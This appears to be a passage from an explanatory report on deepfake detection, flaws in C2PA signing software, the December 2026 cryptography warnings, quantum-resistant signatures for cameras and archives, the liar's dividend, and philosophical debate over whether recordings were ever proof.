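For files without a watermark, the remaining option is software that looks for traces of generation. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fake. Commercial services did best as a group. Some detectors ranked images well from most to least suspicious but classified them poorly at the threshold they were sold with. A detector that called every image fake would have scored 79% on this test, which is a good reason to distrust advertised accuracy. With only 21 genuine images, one extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. Detectors also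 tend to lose accuracy on generators they were not trained on, so impersonation gets easier for a while after each new generator appears.

### Flaws in signing software

Making a fake more realistic does not make it easier to get signed by ordinary signing software. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that such a signature shows only that the software received certain pixels on a certain device. Realism matters when a system also checks the image itself, as Apple's does by examining raw sensor data. A generator that learned to imitate sensor output would weaken that check.

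Models that find software flaws are a nearer threat. A photographer found Nikon's fault in one of his camera's shooting modes, and an AI system can search for such faults much more systematically. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reports that an AI system from the security company AISLE discovered all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, announced in January 2026. AISLE's own count, given in Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (2026), is 20 of the 23 flaws in three consecutive OpenSSL releases.

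An open-source kit for building C2PA tools signs with OpenSSL by default, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.81.0*. There is no sign that any of the OpenSSL flaws let anyone forge a Content Credential, but the kit has had flaws of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes a fault in how the kit validated certificates, the step meant to catch an untrusted signer. It rates the fault as medium, and an attacker had to get the victim to open a malicious page. Adobe's security bulletin and a further bulletin list other flaws in the kit and in c2patool, several of which would crash the software. Nobody seems to have reported whether AI helped find any of the kit's or c2patool's flaws.

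Defenders can use the same systems, and AISLE wrote the accepted fixes for half of the flaws it found. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more will depend on how quickly fixes reach users. A public checking site can install a fix within a day, but a camera may run its original firmware for years. If a flaw exposes the camera's key, the maker has to revoke the certificate, and many validators do not check for revocation.

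### The official warnings of December 2026

Anyone who could calculate a private key from the matching public key could also forge its owner's signature. In early December 2026, officials announced that AI companies had weakened some of the cryptography now in use.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main standards designed to resist quantum computers. The attack would itself need a quantum computer. Two days later, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies issued a statement about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery behind the statement was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's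 paper. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The public therefore cannot tell whether the discovery affects the signatures on photographs. The American agencies said it posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some that software makers use for signing. But it had never approved those methods for such networks, and it did not describe them as broken in its guidance.

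*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptographer who called the warning "quite rare", and reports that eight companies, including Apple and Google, backed a faster move to quantum-resistant methods. The warning is a good reason to plan the replacement of today's signatures, but not to distrust signed photographs now. An ordinary impersonator can film a screen for almost nothing instead of breaking a signature.

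### New signatures for cameras and archives

Before version 2.4, C2PA's specification allowed three families of signature (ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA). A sufficiently large quantum computer would break all three. Tools have to use an algorithm on C2PA's list, so a camera maker cannot adopt an unlisted quantum-resistant one and still follow the standard.

C2PA can retire an ageing signature algorithm by moving it to a second list, for algorithms that tools may use to check old signatures but not to make new ones. This works well if the algorithm is old but unbroken. If somebody has broken it, a forger can calculate an old camera's key, sign a new fake and claim an earlier date. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which is about signed records of AI training data, calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later". C2PA could then ban the algorithm altogether, but every genuine photograph signed with it would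 also fail verification.

Archives can keep their signed photographs verifiable if they timestamp them before quantum computers can break the signatures. Experts expect the hash functions that C2PA uses to withstand quantum computers. A news agency could therefore hash each photograph together with its manifest and have a timestamp server sign the hashes with a quantum-resistant method. If somebody later broke the old signatures, the timestamps would show that the genuine ones existed first. The agency could combine a million hashes under a single timestamp, so the cost would be small. C2PA's format allows software to add a timestamp later without altering the picture, though C2PA would first have to fix the weakness that lets attackers swap timestamps. Most signed pictures on private phones would probably not be timestamped this way.

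Cameras are harder to convert to quantum-resistant signatures because their secure chips may be unable to run a new algorithm. In Apple's system, each sensor creates its permanent key on the production line. The NSA warns that organisations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may face "costly hardware replacement". Signature size is a smaller problem. A signature made with ML-DSA, the main new standard, takes up about 3,300 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 64 for a common ECDSA signature, but both are tiny beside a photograph of several megabytes. Size would matter more for phone calls, where the signed token has to be short.

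The timing is awkward in the United States because California will require new cameras and phones to sign by default from 2028, three years before the 2031 federal deadline for quantum-resistant signatures on the government's most important systems. That deadline doesn't bind camera makers, but many phones sold in 2028 will still be in use in 2031.

ML-DSA is based on lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards. It has also standardised a fallback that relies only on hash functions, though its signatures are longer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. For a camera maker, this means choosing, before the camera goes on sale, a chip that can accept a new algorithm.

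### Epistemic security

Even perfect signatures would protect only part of a society's ability to know what is true. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute in London, covers the wider problem of epistemic security, which is a society's ability to keep producing, sharing and assessing reliable information, especially when it has to act together in a crisis such as a pandemic. The report identifies four kinds of threat: people who degrade the supply of information, deliberately or by mistake; more information than people can attend to; closed communities that reject outside corrections; and the growing difficulty of judging which sources to trust.

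Signed provenance helps mainly with the last of these, and watermarks expose some of the people who pollute the information supply. Neither helps when attention is scarce, because a label is one more thing to read. A closed community can also dismiss the organisation that signed the file. A society can also fail by believing too little. People who ignore a genuine video of a broken dam because it might be AI are in as much danger as people who believe a fake video showing the dam intact.

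### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. A person caught on a genuine recording can then call it a fake and escape blame. Chesney and Citron noted that this benefit grows as campaigns succeed in warning people about deepfakes.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented response in which he made this claim. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another urged supporters to rally against his opponents. When participants had read about the scandal in text, both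 versions raised support for the politician, among members of his own party and others, and did so more than an apology or silence. When participants had watched a video of the scandal, the claims had little or no effect. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

The result for video is reassuring, but it may not last. The experiments predate current video generators, and "that video is fake" was a much less plausible excuse then. In Clark and Lewandowsky's more recent experiment with the bribed official, some participants saw the genuine recording after a false warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake. The warning removed about 36% of the recording's effect on their judgments of guilt. This shows that doubt can weaken the effect of real video too, though the groups were small, and a denial from the accused official would probably achieve less than a warning that seemed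 to come from a neutral source.

Politicians have begun to dismiss real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had dismissed a video of objects being thrown from a White House window as probably AI, although his staff had indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The stakes were trivial, and reporters could contradict him at once because his staff had already spoken.

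Disputes over war footage are harder to settle. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile struck an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Trump initially suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released video as evidence that it was, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). A signature from the Iranian government would have convinced few Americans, because that government was a party to the dispute. Such cases need material from more than one source and investigators whom both sides have some reason to believe.

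Exaggerated estimates of how much is fake also help liars, because a viewer who expects half of all content to be fake will reject far more genuine footage than one who expects a tenth. CBS News reports an estimate by Farid that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Researchers identified 11% as deepfakes in the random sample of posts about wars, floods and politics described earlier. Farid may be counting a broader category, and the researchers will have missed some fakes.

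### Whether recordings were ever proof

Philosophers disagree about how much a society loses when recordings become easy to fake. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings support our trust in what people tell us. They correct particular false accounts, and they make people more honest in general, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a recording might turn up. Rini thinks the second function matters more and would be harder to replace, since nobody notices the lies it prevents.

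Fallis (2021) makes a more formal argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*. A video carries information about an event if it is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. Fakes narrow that difference. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes and that genuine videos catch 50 of them. If fake videos show 9 of the 900 honest officials taking bribes, 50 of the 59 officials on video are guilty, or about 85%. If fake videos show 180, only 50 of 230 are guilty, or about 22%. The genuine videos have not changed, but each video is now much weaker evidence of guilt. A viewer who sensibly responds by doubting every video will not be deceived, but will also no longer learn about the 50 guilty officials.

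Habgood-Coote (2023) rejects the more alarming conclusions in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. People have manipulated photographs since photography began, and he argues that recordings were trustworthy because of social norms about how people make and use them, not because cameras are always accurate. A newspaper that sacks a photographer for altering a picture is enforcing such a norm. On this view, deepfakes belong to a wider set of problems about how a society organises its knowledge, and technical fixes get too much attention. Susser and colleagues note a related criticism, that asking which files AI made distracts from whether those files are used harmfully.

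The dispute is largely about recordings by strangers. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first announced that George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. No institution had vouched for her, yet millions of people believed the video within a day, which is Rini's point. Habgood-Coote could reply that other witnesses and cameras supported the video, and that a court later tested it. Both are partly right. Institutions established what had happened, but they might never have looked closely if the public had dismissed the first video as a probable fake. Better generators threaten this early belief in a stranger's uncorroborated recording, and newsroom norms cannot fully replace it.

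### Two ways to treat an unmarked recording

Viewers need a default assumption about recordings that carry neither a signature nor a watermark. They could assume such a recording is authentic because nothing marks it as synthetic, or doubt it because nobody has signed it. The table shows who would gain and lose if either habit became common.

| | Authentic unless marked synthetic | Doubtful unless signed |
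|---|---|---|
| Gain | Bystanders with any phone; owners of old photographs | Newsrooms and governments that sign; makers of signing devices; whoever controls the trust lists |
| Lose | People whom impersonators copy with unmarked generators | People without signing devices; witnesses who cannot safely sign |
| Best move for an impersonator | Use an open-weight model | Film a screen with a signing phone, or obtain a key |
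| Best move for a liar | Have an AI tool make a trivial edit to the genuine video | Point out that the genuine video has no signature |

Better models make it riskier to assume that unmarked media is real, because more fakes will come from generators that add no mark. That will push people towards distrusting anything unsigned. Susser and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if people sign everything, synthetic or not, and platforms preserve the signatures. Until then, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes, missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved.

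Discounting files that lack credentials would do the most harm to people with cheap or old phones. They are more likely to live in poor countries, and the officials they film would benefit if their evidence were discounted. C2PA adapted its harms assessment to consider citizen journalists and human rights defenders, but a standards body cannot control how viewers treat files without its credentials. The habit would also cast doubt on nearly every photograph taken before cameras could sign files. Archives could limit this damage by timestamping their old pictures now. A reliable timestamp from 2026 would not prove that a picture is real, but it would show that the picture was not made with a generator released later.

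Viewers can doubt an unsigned video attributed to a source that signs everything, while judging a stranger's unsigned clip by who else recorded the event. This takes more effort than applying a single rule to all unsigned videos, and newsrooms will have to do much of the work.
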